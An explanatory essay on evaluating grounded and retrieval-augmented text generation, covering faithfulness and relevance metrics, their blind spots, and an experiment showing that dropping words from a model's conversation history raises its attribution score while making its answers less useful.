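# How removing part of a model's input can raise the faithfulness and attribution scores of its text

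## What a grounded answer owes to its source and to its reader

Grounded generation is the task of writing text that must be supported by a supplied source. A computer program, today almost always a large language model, writes a response in ordinary prose from two inputs. The first is the evidence, which is the source text, such as a web page, a manual or a single sentence from an encyclopedia. The second is the conversation history, which contains the earlier turns of the dialogue and the user's latest message. A customer-service bot that answers from a product manual does grounded generation. So does a program that summarizes news articles, although it usually has no conversation history and its input is nearly all evidence.

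Research on such systems, which are often used for tasks such as question answering, dialogue and summarization, has grown quickly. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) reviewed 134 papers, including 28 from 2023 and 96 from 2024. They also covered about 300 evaluation metrics and rightly complained that researchers use different words for much the same thing.

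Sometimes the user supplies the evidence by pasting a document into the prompt. More often, a search engine takes the user's question and returns a handful of passages, which the system places in the model's input with an instruction to answer from them alone. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis and Perez, 2020), which combined the knowledge a network stores in its weights during training with an outside collection of text it can consult.

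Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above the ordinary search results, are probably the most widely read example. They reach more than two billion people, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026). The researchers sent Google 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026, split the resulting overviews into 98,020 claims, and compared each claim with the pages Google cited. The cited pages did not properly support 11.0% of the claims. Most often the pages did not contain the claim (7.0%), and in fewer cases they contradicted it (2.7%).

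### Two demands

A grounded response must be supported by the evidence and address what the user asked. *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021) includes both requirements in its definition of the task. Given a dialogue history and a body of knowledge, the system should produce a reply that is coherent with the history and attributable to some non-empty part of the knowledge.

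The first property is usually called faithfulness. A response is faithful if the evidence supports everything it asserts. Some papers call this attribution. Both words also name unrelated measures of explanations, as when Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, ask whether a model really drew on the document it cites. Chawla, Rashkin and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue*, use "specificity" to mean how well a response fits its particular conversation, which does not depend on how concrete its language is. They regard the two properties as equally fundamental and often in competition.

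In an invented example of this competition, a user writes that she plans to take her two children to a museum on Monday and asks what their tickets will cost. The evidence is one sentence from the museum's website: "Founded in 1902, the museum is free for under-18s and closes on Mondays." Here are three answers a system might give.

- The copied answer: "Founded in 1902, the museum is free for under-18s and closes on Mondays."
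- The invented price: "What a lovely plan! Children's tickets are £6 each, so that will be £12 for your two."
- The good answer: "Entry is free for under-18s, but the museum closes on Mondays, so you will need to pick another day."

The copied answer must be faithful, since every word of it is in the evidence, but it is a poor reply. The user asked for a price and gets a founding date, and she has to notice for herself that the last few words mean her plan won't work. She will probably notice when the source is one sentence long, but she might not if the system had copied out ten pages.

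The reply with the invented price works much better as conversation. It responds to her plan, answers exactly the question she asked and does the multiplication for her.

The good answer meets both demands by selecting which facts to include. It leaves out 1902, which is true but of no use to the user, and includes the Monday closure, which she did not ask about but badly needs to know. Nothing in the evidence marks one fact as more important than another. Only the user's mention of Monday shows that the closure matters, so a system without the conversation history has no basis for selecting it.

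Much of the research on this problem uses Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of real dialogues with the same structure. To build it, Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) paired crowdworkers as a "wizard" and an "apprentice". The apprentice played a curious learner. The wizard could see Wikipedia passages that the apprentice could not, and before each reply picked the most relevant sentence or declared that none was relevant. The collection contains 22,311 dialogues on 1,365 topics. Researchers train a model to take the wizard's place, usually with the chosen sentence as its evidence. Wizards were told not simply to parrot the passage but to use it to craft a relevant reply, and to make it fun if they could. They therefore had to serve both the source and the reader, with some emphasis on the reader.

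### The "according to" test

To compare systems on faithfulness, researchers need to agree on what it means for a source to support a sentence. For a long time they did not, and they wrote new instructions for human raters in each study, often without publishing them. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a common standard called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS).

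The central test is whether a typical listener, given a source passage *P* and a sentence *s*, would agree to the statement "According to *P*, *s*." If a museum's website says that entry is free for under-18s, the listener would accept "According to the museum's website, entry is free for under-18s" but not "According to the museum's website, children's tickets are £6 each."

The difficulty is that sentences in a conversation rarely stand alone. Rashkin and her coauthors use an exchange about George Harrison, in which the user asks how old he was when his first solo album came out and the system replies that "he was 25 years old." Nobody can check that against a source without knowing who "he" is and which moment the sentence refers to. The definition therefore brings in the *explicature*, a paraphrase that keeps the meaning of the sentence but can be understood without the conversation: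 George Harrison was 25 years old when "Wonderwall Music" was released. In full, a sentence is attributable if four conditions hold:

1. The system supplies a passage *P* along with the sentence.
2. The sentence is interpretable in its context, so that it has an explicature at all.
3. The explicature is a declarative statement that stands on its own. (Questions and commands fall outside the definition.)
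4. A generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, [the explicature]."

Raters follow the same order. They first see the conversation and the response without the source, and say whether they can understand the response. Hiding the source matters because a rater who has read it will unconsciously fill in what a vague sentence leaves out. If the response is clear, they then see the source and say whether it supports *all* of the information in the response. A response that dates the New York subway's opening to "late 1904" fails if the source gives only the year.

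Under the instructions, raters should also ignore whether the source is trustworthy and, for conversational answers, "not take into account the degree of relevance" of the response to the user's question. In one published example, a user asks in what era the British Invasion in music happened, and the system replies with a list of bands at the forefront of it, including the Beatles and the Rolling Stones. The raters marked the response as attributable because the source contains that list, even though the response gives no era. By the same rule, a system that told the museum visitor only that the museum dates from 1902 would get full marks for attribution.

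### Why separate the questions

Raters are asked about support separately because people instinctively judge text as a whole. Rashkin and colleagues report that it was hard to teach raters to do otherwise. A rater who weighs everything together may forgive an invented price because the reply is friendly, or mark down a true statement because it is dull, so the rating no longer measures support. When the questions were asked separately, the five raters per response agreed fairly well on attribution. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, ranged from 0.69 to 0.79 across four datasets.

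The ratings were also lower, as they should be, when the team withheld the source document from a model trained to answer questions. Raters found at most about a quarter of that model's interpretable answers attributable, compared with at least 87% for models that were trained on the same questions and answers but could read the document.

Scoring faithfulness and relevance separately also helps developers see what to fix. A system that makes up prices needs a different repair from one that recites irrelevant founding dates, and a single combined score would not distinguish them. Later evaluations have mostly kept the two scores separate. *Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge* (2025), which tests models on questions from people who want to study abroad, scores faithfulness separately from "answer relevancy", defined as how directly and comprehensively a response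 addresses the question, regardless of the evidence.

Measuring attribution does no harm as long as somebody also measures how well the answer serves its reader. Rashkin and colleagues called attribution "necessary but not sufficient" for good text and meant other measures to accompany it. Problems arise when people rank systems by attribution alone. In the Rashkin study, raters judged about 200 Wizard of Wikipedia replies from each of four models and from the human wizards, all responding to turns where the apprentice had just asked something. A model tuned to stay close to its evidence scored 92.4%, while the human wizards scored 15.6%, lower than all four models.

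The humans had not been told to be strictly faithful to the source, so their low scores don't show that they were the worst conversationalists. One of them, asked about visiting Kentucky, answered that their parents came from there. That is a fine reply, but no Wikipedia sentence can support it. News summaries show a similar pattern. A system that only copies sentences from the article scored 99.4%, one that writes its own wording scored 87.2%, and highlights written by journalists scored 54.1%. The journalists' score is partly due to real lapses in support, because they took for granted things that were not in the article. But much of the gap between the top and bottom of these rankings comes from how much the writer copied.

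### What goes unmeasured

A rating of support doesn't measure whether the response addresses the question or whether it leaves out something the reader needed. An answer that tells the museum visitor only "Entry is free for under-18s" is faithful and on topic, but a family relying on it could arrive to find the museum closed.

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and examined the AI Overviews it returned. They used a classifier to check whether the cited pages supported each statement, and a language model to grade each overview against a list of points that physicians had written for that question. After a correction for the classifier's mistakes, the cited pages supported an estimated 56.7% of the statements that could be checked. That is far worse than the figure from Xu and colleagues, but the questions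 were harder and the checker was different. On the physicians' lists, the overviews received 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Even the lost accuracy points were mostly due to missing content, and stated errors accounted for 11% of them.

The correlation between how well an overview's sources supported it and how accurate and complete it was came to 0.01. On shorter questions it was 0.06, which is detectable but tiny. Overviews that cited no sources were about as accurate and complete as the rest. Both automatic graders make errors, which push the correlation toward zero. Still, using the support score to pick the overviews most useful to a patient would have worked little better than chance.

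In grounded generation, faithfulness to the source and responsiveness to the user can conflict, because a system can easily achieve one by giving up the other. It can copy the source without addressing the user, or chat with the user and ignore the source. Chawla and colleagues could push a model toward either extreme just by dropping words from one of its inputs, without improving the model. A score for one quality can therefore rise because the system has lost the other, and readers can't tell this from that score alone.

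## How faithfulness and fit to the conversation are scored

Trained raters are slow and expensive, so researchers usually estimate faithfulness and fit with software. The software takes some or all of three texts: the response *y*, the evidence *e* and the conversation history *x*. Many of the problems with these scores arise because the usual faithfulness scores don't measure how well *y* suits *x*, and the usual fit scores are computed without *e*.

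### Counting words and testing entailment

The simplest way to estimate faithfulness is to count words. Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*, used "lexical precision", the share of the words in *y* that also appear in *e*. The copied answer repeats all 13 words of the museum's sentence ("Founded in 1902, the museum is free for under-18s and closes on Mondays"), so it scores 1.0. Nine of the good answer's 19 words are in the evidence, so it scores 0.47. The reply with the invented price shares only the word "for" with the evidence and scores 0.06.

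The answer with the invented price correctly scores lowest, but the good answer loses half its marks for using words that aren't in the evidence. Worse, "The museum is free on Mondays" would score a perfect 1.0, since all six of its words are in the evidence. Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that a response can reverse the meaning by dropping the word "not" and still score well. Natural conversation also scores low, with the human wizards' replies in the Wizard of Wikipedia training data averaging 0.43.

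An entailment model gets closer to meaning. It is a classifier that takes two texts and estimates whether the second follows from the first. Chawla and colleagues used RoBERTa, a language model, after training it on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labeled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Their attribution score is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to entailment:

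*A*(*y*, *e*) = log *p*(*e* entails *y*)

The highest value is 0, when the model assigns a probability of 1 that the evidence entails the response. A probability of 0.5 gives −0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives −4.6. The neutral label covers responses that the evidence neither supports nor rules out. Rashkin and her coauthors merged it with contradiction into one "non-entailing" category, because they cared only about whether the evidence supports the response.

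### Checking claim by claim

An entailment score for a whole response doesn't show how much of the response is at fault. Claim checking deals with this by splitting the response up. The best-known version is RAGAS, an evaluation toolkit that Es, James and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Ragas*. It relies on a judge model, which is a language model prompted to grade another model's output, and works in three steps:

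1. The judge model reads the user's question and the response, and rewrites each sentence of the response as one or more short statements.
2. It compares each statement with the evidence and answers yes or no to whether the evidence supports it.
3. The program divides the number of supported statements |*V*| by the number of all statements |*S*|, so that *F* = |*V*| / |*S*|.

Ragas' current documentation page, *Faithfulness*, gives an example in which the evidence describes Einstein as German-born and gives his birth date as 14 March 1879. A response that puts his birth in Germany on 20 March contains two statements. The evidence supports only one of them, so the response scores 0.5.

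To test RAGAS, Es and colleagues took 50 Wikipedia pages about recent events and had ChatGPT answer a question about each one twice, once with the page's introduction and once without it. Human annotators picked the more faithful answer in each pair, and RAGAS agreed with them 95% of the time. Asking ChatGPT to score each answer from 0 to 10 gave 72% agreement. The test was fairly easy, because ChatGPT wrote one answer in every pair without the source.

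### Supported, or merely not contradicted

Claim checkers also need a rule for claims that the evidence doesn't mention. RAGAS requires the evidence to support the claim. By default, DeepEval, another popular toolkit, requires only that the claim not contradict any fact in the retrieved text, according to its *Faithfulness* documentation page.

The invented reply to the museum visitor claims that children's tickets cost £6 each and that two of them cost £12. Against the full evidence, both rules reject both claims, because under-18s get in free. If the evidence is shortened to "Founded in 1902, the museum closes on Mondays.", it neither supports nor contradicts a price. The reply still scores 0 under the "supported" rule, but its score under the "not contradicted" rule rises from 0 to a perfect 1.0, even though the price is still made up. A system with no evidence at all scored 0.978 in *Benchmarking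 Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) for the same reason.

Users of these toolkits can easily miss the difference. The questions and answers at the bottom of the same DeepEval page describe the stricter rule, which counts a true claim as unfaithful if it is absent from the retrieved text. An optional setting, off by default, withholds credit from ambiguous claims. In another mode, a separate model called Jev answers three questions about the whole response, and the toolkit takes a weighted average of the answers: whether the evidence supports every claim (half the weight), whether any claim contradicts the evidence (a quarter), and how well the evidence grounds the response overall (a quarter). A reported "DeepEval faithfulness" score is therefore ambiguous unless the developer also gives the settings.

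The "supported" rule is safer, but it can mark down good responses. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested models on three-part questions with reference material that often covered only some of the parts. For the missing parts, a model should say that the material doesn't cover them. Mohammadi labeled 20 responses by hand and found five free of unsupported claims. RAGAS scored all 20 below 1, including those five, because it counted advice, sums worked out from the supplied figures, and even "I don't have that information" as unsupported. Similarly, a strict checker could give the good museum answer two out of three because it tells the visitor to pick another day, while the copied answer gets full marks.

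### Scoring the fit to the conversation

For specificity, Chawla and colleagues turned to DialoGPT, a language model trained to continue conversations. They had it calculate how probable the response was as the next turn:

*S*(*y*, *x*) = log *p*(*y* given *x*)

DialoGPT only scores the response and plays no part in writing it. It assigns a probability to each word in turn, given the conversation history and the words before it. The log-probability of the whole response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words. A reply that ignores the question should contain words with low probabilities, which lower the sum.

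Length also lowers the score unless it is corrected for, because each word adds a term to the sum and no term can be above zero. If DialoGPT gave each word a one-in-ten chance, "Sounds like fun!" would score −6.9 and the 19-word good answer −43.7. Stock phrases have a further advantage because they are fairly likely in almost any conversation. Chawla and colleagues report that DialoGPT prefers short, bland phrases, which is a problem for a measure of how specific a reply is.

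Developers of retrieval systems more often use answer relevancy, which also relies on a judge model. In RAGAS, the judge model reads the response and writes questions that the response would answer, three by default. The program converts these questions and the user's own question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then averages how closely each generated question matches the user's. For the invented price, a likely question is "How much are children's tickets?", which is almost exactly the visitor's question. For the copied answer, it might be "When was the museum founded?" The invented price would probably score higher, and the documentation page Ragas' *Answer Relevancy* states that the metric doesn't evaluate accuracy.

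DeepEval splits the response into statements and reports the share that are relevant to the user's input. According to DeepEval's *Answer Relevancy*, caveats and preamble count against the response even when the core answer is correct, so an honest warning can lower this score too. Relevancy and faithfulness scores can differ widely. In *Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge*, an open-source model had the weakest faithfulness of all the models tested but ranked near the top for relevancy.

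### What each score leaves out

| Score | Texts it uses | Damage it cannot register |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | *y*, *e* | The response ignores the user |
| Entailment, *A*(*y*, *e*) | *y*, *e* | The response ignores the user |
| Claim checking | *y*, *e*, and the question when splitting *y* | The response ignores the user |
| Specificity, *S*(*y*, *x*) | *y*, *x* | The response ignores or contradicts the evidence |
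| Answer relevancy | *y* and the question | The response ignores or contradicts the evidence |

Suppose a system normally writes *y* from the history *x* and the evidence *e*, but writes *y*′ from *e* alone when somebody deletes the history. An evaluator compares the faithfulness of the two responses by computing *A*(*y*, *e*) and *A*(*y*′, *e*), neither of which includes the history. If *y*′ follows the evidence more closely because the system had no other input, *A* rises even if the response no longer makes sense to the user. The same holds for *S* when somebody deletes the evidence. Claim checking has the same limitation even though it uses the question. The question helps the judge model turn "he was 25" into a full statement, but the response gets no credit for answering it.

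The extreme case is the copy baseline, a system that ignores the user's message and returns the evidence word for word. Any text entails itself, so a working entailment model gives a probability close to 1, and *A* is close to its maximum of 0. Word overlap is exactly 1.0, and a claim checker should find every claim supported.

Chawla and colleagues scaled their results between two baselines. They gave the copy baseline an attribution of 1 and a specificity of 0, and they gave DialoGPT's reply to the conversation, written without the evidence, an attribution of 0 and a specificity of 1. On this scale, the human wizards' replies scored 0.189 for attribution and 0.297 for specificity, while T5, a language model trained on such replies, scored 0.639 and 0.385. The wizards' low attribution is partly fair, because they often added things that were not in the evidence. It is harder to believe that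 they were worse than T5 at replying to the person they were talking to. Chawla's team suspects that the automatic scoring works poorly on the richer and more varied sentences that people write.

### A score that uses all three texts

Leaving out the history also leads to mistakes about faithfulness itself. "You will need to pick another day" follows from the museum's sentence together with the visitor's plan to come on Monday, but it doesn't follow from the museum's sentence alone. Nandwani, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation*, therefore call a response faithful if the evidence and the history together entail it. Their score, PMI-Faith, is:

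PMI-Faith(*y*, *e*, *x*) = log *p*(*y* given *e* and *x*) − log *p*(*y* given *x*)

An ordinary language model calculates the probability of the response twice, once with the evidence in its input and once without. The score is the difference between the two log probabilities, which measures how much the evidence raised the probability of the response. Suppose a user asks whether the museum is open on Monday and the system replies "No, it isn't." An entailment model given only the evidence and the reply can't determine what "it" refers to or what the reply denies. A language model that also has the question might give the reply a probability of 0.1 without the evidence and 0.6 with it, for a score of log 6, or about 1.8. The probability of "Yes, it is" might fall from 0.3 to 0.02, for a score of about −2.7.

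PMI-Faith fixes the scoring of short replies and pronouns, but it doesn't reward a response for fitting the conversation. A reply that fits is more probable both with the evidence and without it, and subtracting one log probability from the other cancels much of that advantage. The copy baseline can still score very well. In a made-up but plausible example, the copied museum sentence has a log probability of −8 with the evidence and −60 without it, for a score of 52. The good answer, at −30 and −55, scores only 25.

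Nandwani and colleagues also used PMI-Faith to write responses, choosing each word by a weighted mix of its ordinary probability and its PMI-Faith score. A small weight on PMI-Faith, with the choice limited to fairly likely words, raised faithfulness from 0.52 to 0.58 on one dataset. Relevance, measured as overlap with a human-written reply, stayed at 0.40. With PMI-Faith alone and no limit on word choice, relevance fell to 0.05 and the output was no longer English. The method also can't handle greetings, since no document makes "Hello!" more likely.

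### Testing the scores

Dziri and colleagues built a benchmark called BEGIN to test whether automatic metrics measure attribution. They collected about 12,000 responses from four dialogue models, and three annotators labeled each response as fully attributable, not attributable, or generic (such as "I don't know about that"). They then compared these labels with the scores from various automatic metrics.

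On average, all the similarity and question-based metrics scored unsupported responses that copied long stretches of the evidence higher than supported responses that paraphrased it. In the museum example, this would mean ranking "Founded in 1902, the museum is free for under-18s and closes on Sundays" above "Kids get in for nothing." Entailment classifiers made the same kinds of mistake, and none scored above 46% on F1, which combines the share of a classifier's labels that are right with the share of cases it finds.

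The metrics were worse at telling supported responses from unsupported ones when the sources were long. The evidence averaged 27 words in Wizard of Wikipedia and more than 200 in the two other datasets, where several metrics gave supported and unsupported responses nearly identical scores. Many metrics also failed to separate harmless generic replies from unsupported ones.

PMI-Faith did better on the same benchmark. Nandwani and colleagues used it to identify the fully attributable responses, and it reached an F1 of 0.697. The best earlier metric, Q², which generates questions about the response and checks whether the evidence gives the same answers, reached 0.610. A version of PMI-Faith without the history reached 0.643, so the history accounted for a good part of the gain. The full PMI-Faith was 83% accurate, but calling every response unfaithful would have been right 77% of the time.

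BEGIN dates from 2021, and its dialogue models are primitive by current standards. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested six newer metrics in a similar way on summaries. They trained a small classifier on surface features such as word overlap and used its mistakes to identify hard cases, on which all six metrics did worse.

The researchers next compared two kinds of change to summaries with factual errors, corrections made by people and harmless rewordings by GPT-4. A good metric should respond to the corrections and barely change for the rewordings, but several metrics changed as much or more for the rewordings. MiniCheck and UniEval, two models built for this kind of evaluation, often gave lower scores when a rewording used a negation, for example when "mistakenly believed" became "did not realize". Scores on most of the metrics also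 rose when the researchers added random sentences from the source to the end of a faulty summary without fixing the error, sometimes by more than for an actual correction.

Adding the empty phrase "the document discusses" to the end of a summary raised its scores on four metrics by roughly 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting its factual errors did. In a hand-picked example, a similar phrase raised a sentence about the PlayStation 4 from 0.33 to 0.76 on the AlignScore metric.

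GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge with a simple grading prompt, was the most robust of the six. Padding and harmless edits had little effect on its scores, but it sometimes relied on facts from its training instead of the source. Ramprasad and Wallace tested this with Wikipedia articles altered to state falsehoods. Summaries that matched the altered article should have scored higher. In about 3% of cases, the model instead gave the higher score to a summary that was true in the real world but unsupported by the article. With unaltered articles, it scored the unsupported summary higher only 0.2% of the time.

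Judge models have improved much since then, but the choice of judge can still change the result of a comparison. Mohammadi measured how often two models handled each part of a question correctly, without telling them to stay within the reference material. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, Haiku itself scored 0.54 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.44. When the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded the same responses, Haiku scored 0.30 and Llama 0.32, so Haiku's lead disappeared. The test had only 30 cases, and Haiku may have favored its own answers, though Sonnet found many more unsupported additions in both models' responses than Haiku did.

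Like the older metrics, judge models favor copied wording. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) compared a judge model with human raters on interpretations of what people had said in qualitative research. Where they disagreed about faithfulness, the judge model often marked down inferences that the humans accepted, because the speaker had not explicitly stated them. It also gave top marks to responses that echoed the speaker's topic and added almost nothing, which the humans rated as weak.

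## The experiment that dropped words from the evidence and the history

If a faithfulness score doesn't take the conversation into account, a developer should be able to raise it by hiding the conversation from the system. Chawla and colleagues tried this, and also tried removing evidence to raise the specificity score. They expected both methods to work because making a model rely more on one input should raise the matching score.

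The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) T5-base, a small version of T5 with about 220 million parameters, on the 73,571 training examples in Wizard of Wikipedia. They trained it to write the wizard's reply, given the conversation and the sentence the wizard had picked. They then ran it on the 3,905 examples in the validation set, which it had not trained on.

The team changed the input only at this last stage, by dropping some of the words from either the evidence or the conversation history before passing it to T5. They repeated the run with several fractions of the words dropped. They used the same T5 model throughout, with no further training or new instructions, so any change in the scores had to come from the missing words.

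In the museum conversation, suppose the visitor writes "I'm taking my two children to the museum on Monday. What will their tickets cost?" With about half the words dropped, T5 might receive "taking my to the museum What their". The question about price and the plan to come on Monday are both gone, so T5 can at most tell her something about the museum. Dropping half the words from the evidence might leave "Founded in the museum for and on", which contains no facts.

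A different draw could remove only words the answer doesn't need, so the damage grows gradually with the rate of dropping. T5 needs at least "Monday" and "cost" to write the good answer. If each word has an independent 30% chance of being dropped, both remain 49% of the time, and this falls to 25% when the chance is 50%.

The scores moved as the team had predicted. Dropping words from the history raised attribution and lowered specificity, and dropping words from the evidence did the opposite. Chawla and colleagues plot the two scores against each other and draw conclusions from the direction of the changes, not their size. Even so, the direction shows a problem with ranking systems by a single score. A leaderboard sorted by attribution would have put the T5 with the damaged history above the undamaged one, although it was the same model doing the same job with less information.

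### Why the scores moved

T5 receives its input as one long string. In Chawla's generation models, the user's latest message comes first, then the evidence, then the older turns in reverse order. As T5 writes each word of its reply, a mechanism called attention gives every part of the string a weight, and the weights always add up to 1. If half the history is removed, T5 still has to write a reply from what remains, and the weight that half would have received goes to the remaining text, much of which is evidence. Attention weights are only a rough guide to what influences a model's output, but they show why removing one input also affects how T5 uses the rest.

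T5's output also depends on what it learned during fine-tuning. The wizards took much of their wording from the evidence, so T5 learned that repeating the evidence is often a good guess. It uses the conversation history to determine when to do something else, including which fact to pick, whether to open with "yes" or "no", and what to leave out. Without that information, it can do little except repeat the evidence.

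T5 sometimes copied the evidence even when it had both inputs in full. In one published example, the user asks where classical music originated, and the evidence sentence is about how European art music's system of written notation sets it apart from other music. T5 returned the sentence word for word, starting with "the major time divisions of western art music are as follows". An entailment model should give this reply a nearly perfect score, even though it doesn't answer the user's question.

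Without the evidence, T5 has only the conversation and whatever it stored in its weights during training. The museum visitor's message calls for a ticket price, but the input doesn't contain one, so T5 has to generate a plausible price from its weights. The reply can therefore fit the conversation very well and still be false.

The team dropped words only from T5's input, so the scoring models still received the complete texts. The entailment score doesn't use the history, so the harm from dropping words from the history shows up only in DialoGPT's specificity score. Anyone who computes only the attribution score will see an improvement.

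Nandwani and colleagues suggest that faithfulness metrics leave out the history because researchers may have wanted one definition that works across several tasks, some of which, such as summarization, have no conversation to include. That choice is sensible for comparing summarizers, but it becomes a problem when researchers apply the same metric to dialogue, where the system uses the history as well as the evidence.

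### A worked example with invented numbers

We can use the three answers to the museum visitor to trace how the effect changes the scores. The numbers here are made up. Each answer has an attribution score *A* and a specificity score *S*, both from 0 to 1, and the probability that the system gives each answer depends on the system's input.

| Answer | *A* | *S* | Probability, full input | Probability, no history | Probability, no evidence |
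|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Good | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Invented price | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

The good answer gets 0.8 for attribution instead of 1.0 because automatic scorers tend to mark down paraphrase and advice.

The system's average score is the score of each answer multiplied by its probability, added up. With the full input:

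*A* = 0.30 × 1.0 + 0.50 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.72

*S* = 0.30 × 0.2 + 0.50 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.64

The same sum for the other two columns gives:

| Input | Average *A* | Average *S* | Share of good answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.72 | 0.64 | 50% |
| No history | 0.905 | 0.385 | 25% |
| No evidence | 0.25 | 0.85 | 15% |

The system without the history scores highest on attribution, and the system without the evidence scores highest on specificity. An evaluator who looks at only one of these scores will therefore not choose the system with the full input, although it gives the good answer at least twice as often as either of the other two.

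Removing the history raises *A* by 0.185. Most of that, 0.135, comes from the 15% of cases in which the system used to invent a price and now copies the source. Each of these switches raises *A* by 0.9, and *A* should rise because the text has become more faithful. The other 0.05 comes from the 25% of cases in which the system used to give the good answer and now copies the source. Both answers are faithful, so this part of the increase reflects no gain in faithfulness, and the visitor no longer gets the answer she needed.

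Without the history, the system's responses do contain fewer made-up claims, so its higher attribution score is accurate in that sense. But this doesn't make it a better system, because its responses mostly no longer address the question.

### Earlier signs of the trade-off

Researchers had been corrupting conversation histories for some years before this, for a different purpose. *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?* (Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues, 2019) tested whether dialogue models used the history at all. The researchers trained small models on intact conversations, then shuffled, reversed or deleted parts of the history at test time. One of their ten manipulations dropped 30% of the words in every turn.

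The experiment measured the damage by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the reply a person actually gave. Perplexity rose only slightly. For the transformer model (the same general design as T5), dropping 30% of the words raised it from 28.7 to 29.9 on a collection of everyday conversations. On another collection, removing every noun from the history raised perplexity from 40.8 to 41.1. The models had evidently made little use of the missing words.

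These models had no evidence document, so the study can't show anything about faithfulness. It does help with reading the later result, because dropping words can change a model's output only if the model was using them. Had T5 ignored the history as thoroughly as Sankar's models did, thinning it would have left both scores about where they were. (*CHARP* (2024), a later benchmark, probes whether dialogue systems that do have evidence take the history into account.)

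The trade-off was also known from earlier work. According to Chawla, when Rashkin and colleagues used control codes to make a model stick to its evidence, its text often became less specific as attribution improved. Other groups had found that attribution traded off against engagement, diversity and fluency.

*Characterizing Attribution and Fluency Tradeoffs for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Aksitov, Chang and colleagues, 2023) is the study closest to Chawla's in method, and it used much larger models. The researchers gave 100 question-and-answer dialogues to Google's PaLM in three sizes, from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters. They estimated attribution with an entailment model, and fluency by prompting PaLM to judge whether the reply made sense in its dialogue. Their "fluency" is therefore fairly close to what Chawla's team calls specificity.

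In one test, they gradually replaced dialogue with evidence while keeping the amount of input to the largest model roughly constant. They started with the whole dialogue and no evidence, then removed turns, oldest first, and added sentences of evidence until the model had all the evidence and none of the dialogue, not even the user's question. As the dialogue was replaced, attribution rose and fluency fell. This looks like Chawla's result, but both parts of the input changed at every step, so the added evidence may account for the whole rise in attribution.

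Removing history did not always raise attribution. In another comparison, the model received the full evidence and the user's last question but none of the earlier turns. These runs landed in the middle of the plot, below the runs with full input on both scores.

The results may differ because the researchers removed different things. Aksitov's team used a version of the dialogues in which the questions had been rewritten to make sense on their own, and they credit this for how well fluency held up. Chawla's team dropped words from the whole history, including the user's latest message. A clear question may make a model less likely to recite its source, which could explain why attribution didn't rise in Aksitov's runs, but not why it fell. Whether a shorter history raises attribution seems to depend on the model and on which part of the history is removed.

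### How far the result carries

Chawla's experiment used one small model and one dataset. The team mentions that T5-large, the next size up, showed similar trends in initial experiments, but the remark comes in a discussion of their other models and may not apply to the dropping test. Replies in Wizard of Wikipedia are one or two sentences long and the evidence is usually a single sentence, which leaves little room for a system to be partly faithful or partly responsive.

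The dataset may also understate the harm of losing the history. A human wizard had read the conversation and picked an evidence sentence that suited it, so T5 could copy that sentence without using the history and still say something roughly on topic. If a retrieval system supplies several passages, some of them irrelevant, a model without the history could copy an irrelevant one.

Dropping random words removes information, but it also turns the input into broken English of a kind absent from T5's training data. Some of the shift may be due to this garbling. Removing complete sentences or turns would test this, and would be closer to what happens in practice when a developer shortens a long conversation to save money.

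The scores may not have measured what they were supposed to. The attribution result seems fairly safe, since a model that loses the question but keeps the evidence should copy more. The specificity result is less certain because of DialoGPT's bias toward short, bland replies. A T5 without evidence might well write more of these, which could raise the specificity score without making the replies fit the conversation any better.

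Human ratings would settle this, but the team collected none for the outputs generated after words were dropped from the input. Their annotators rated 100 examples from systems that had their full inputs. The systems with higher attribution also tended to have lower specificity in these ratings, but the gaps between systems were much smaller than in the automatic scores. People would probably notice the same trade-off when words are dropped, but we don't know how large they would find it.

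The biggest gap is that nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on a current language model, dropping words from each input in turn and scoring both qualities. The nearest work is research on prompt compression, which shortens the input to make a model cheaper to run. In *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared several compression methods, including random removal of half the words as a baseline. They tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, then checked 120 responses per task by hand for hallucinations (made-up content).

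Removing half the words from the prompt raised the share of summaries containing a hallucination from 10% to 77%. The rate rose from 18% to 53% for questions on short texts and from 33% to 65% for questions on long ones. The researchers mainly attribute the increase to lost information, because models that receive incomplete sentences tend to fill the gaps with their own content. This agrees with the T5 result for dropped evidence, and the models here are far more capable than T5-base.

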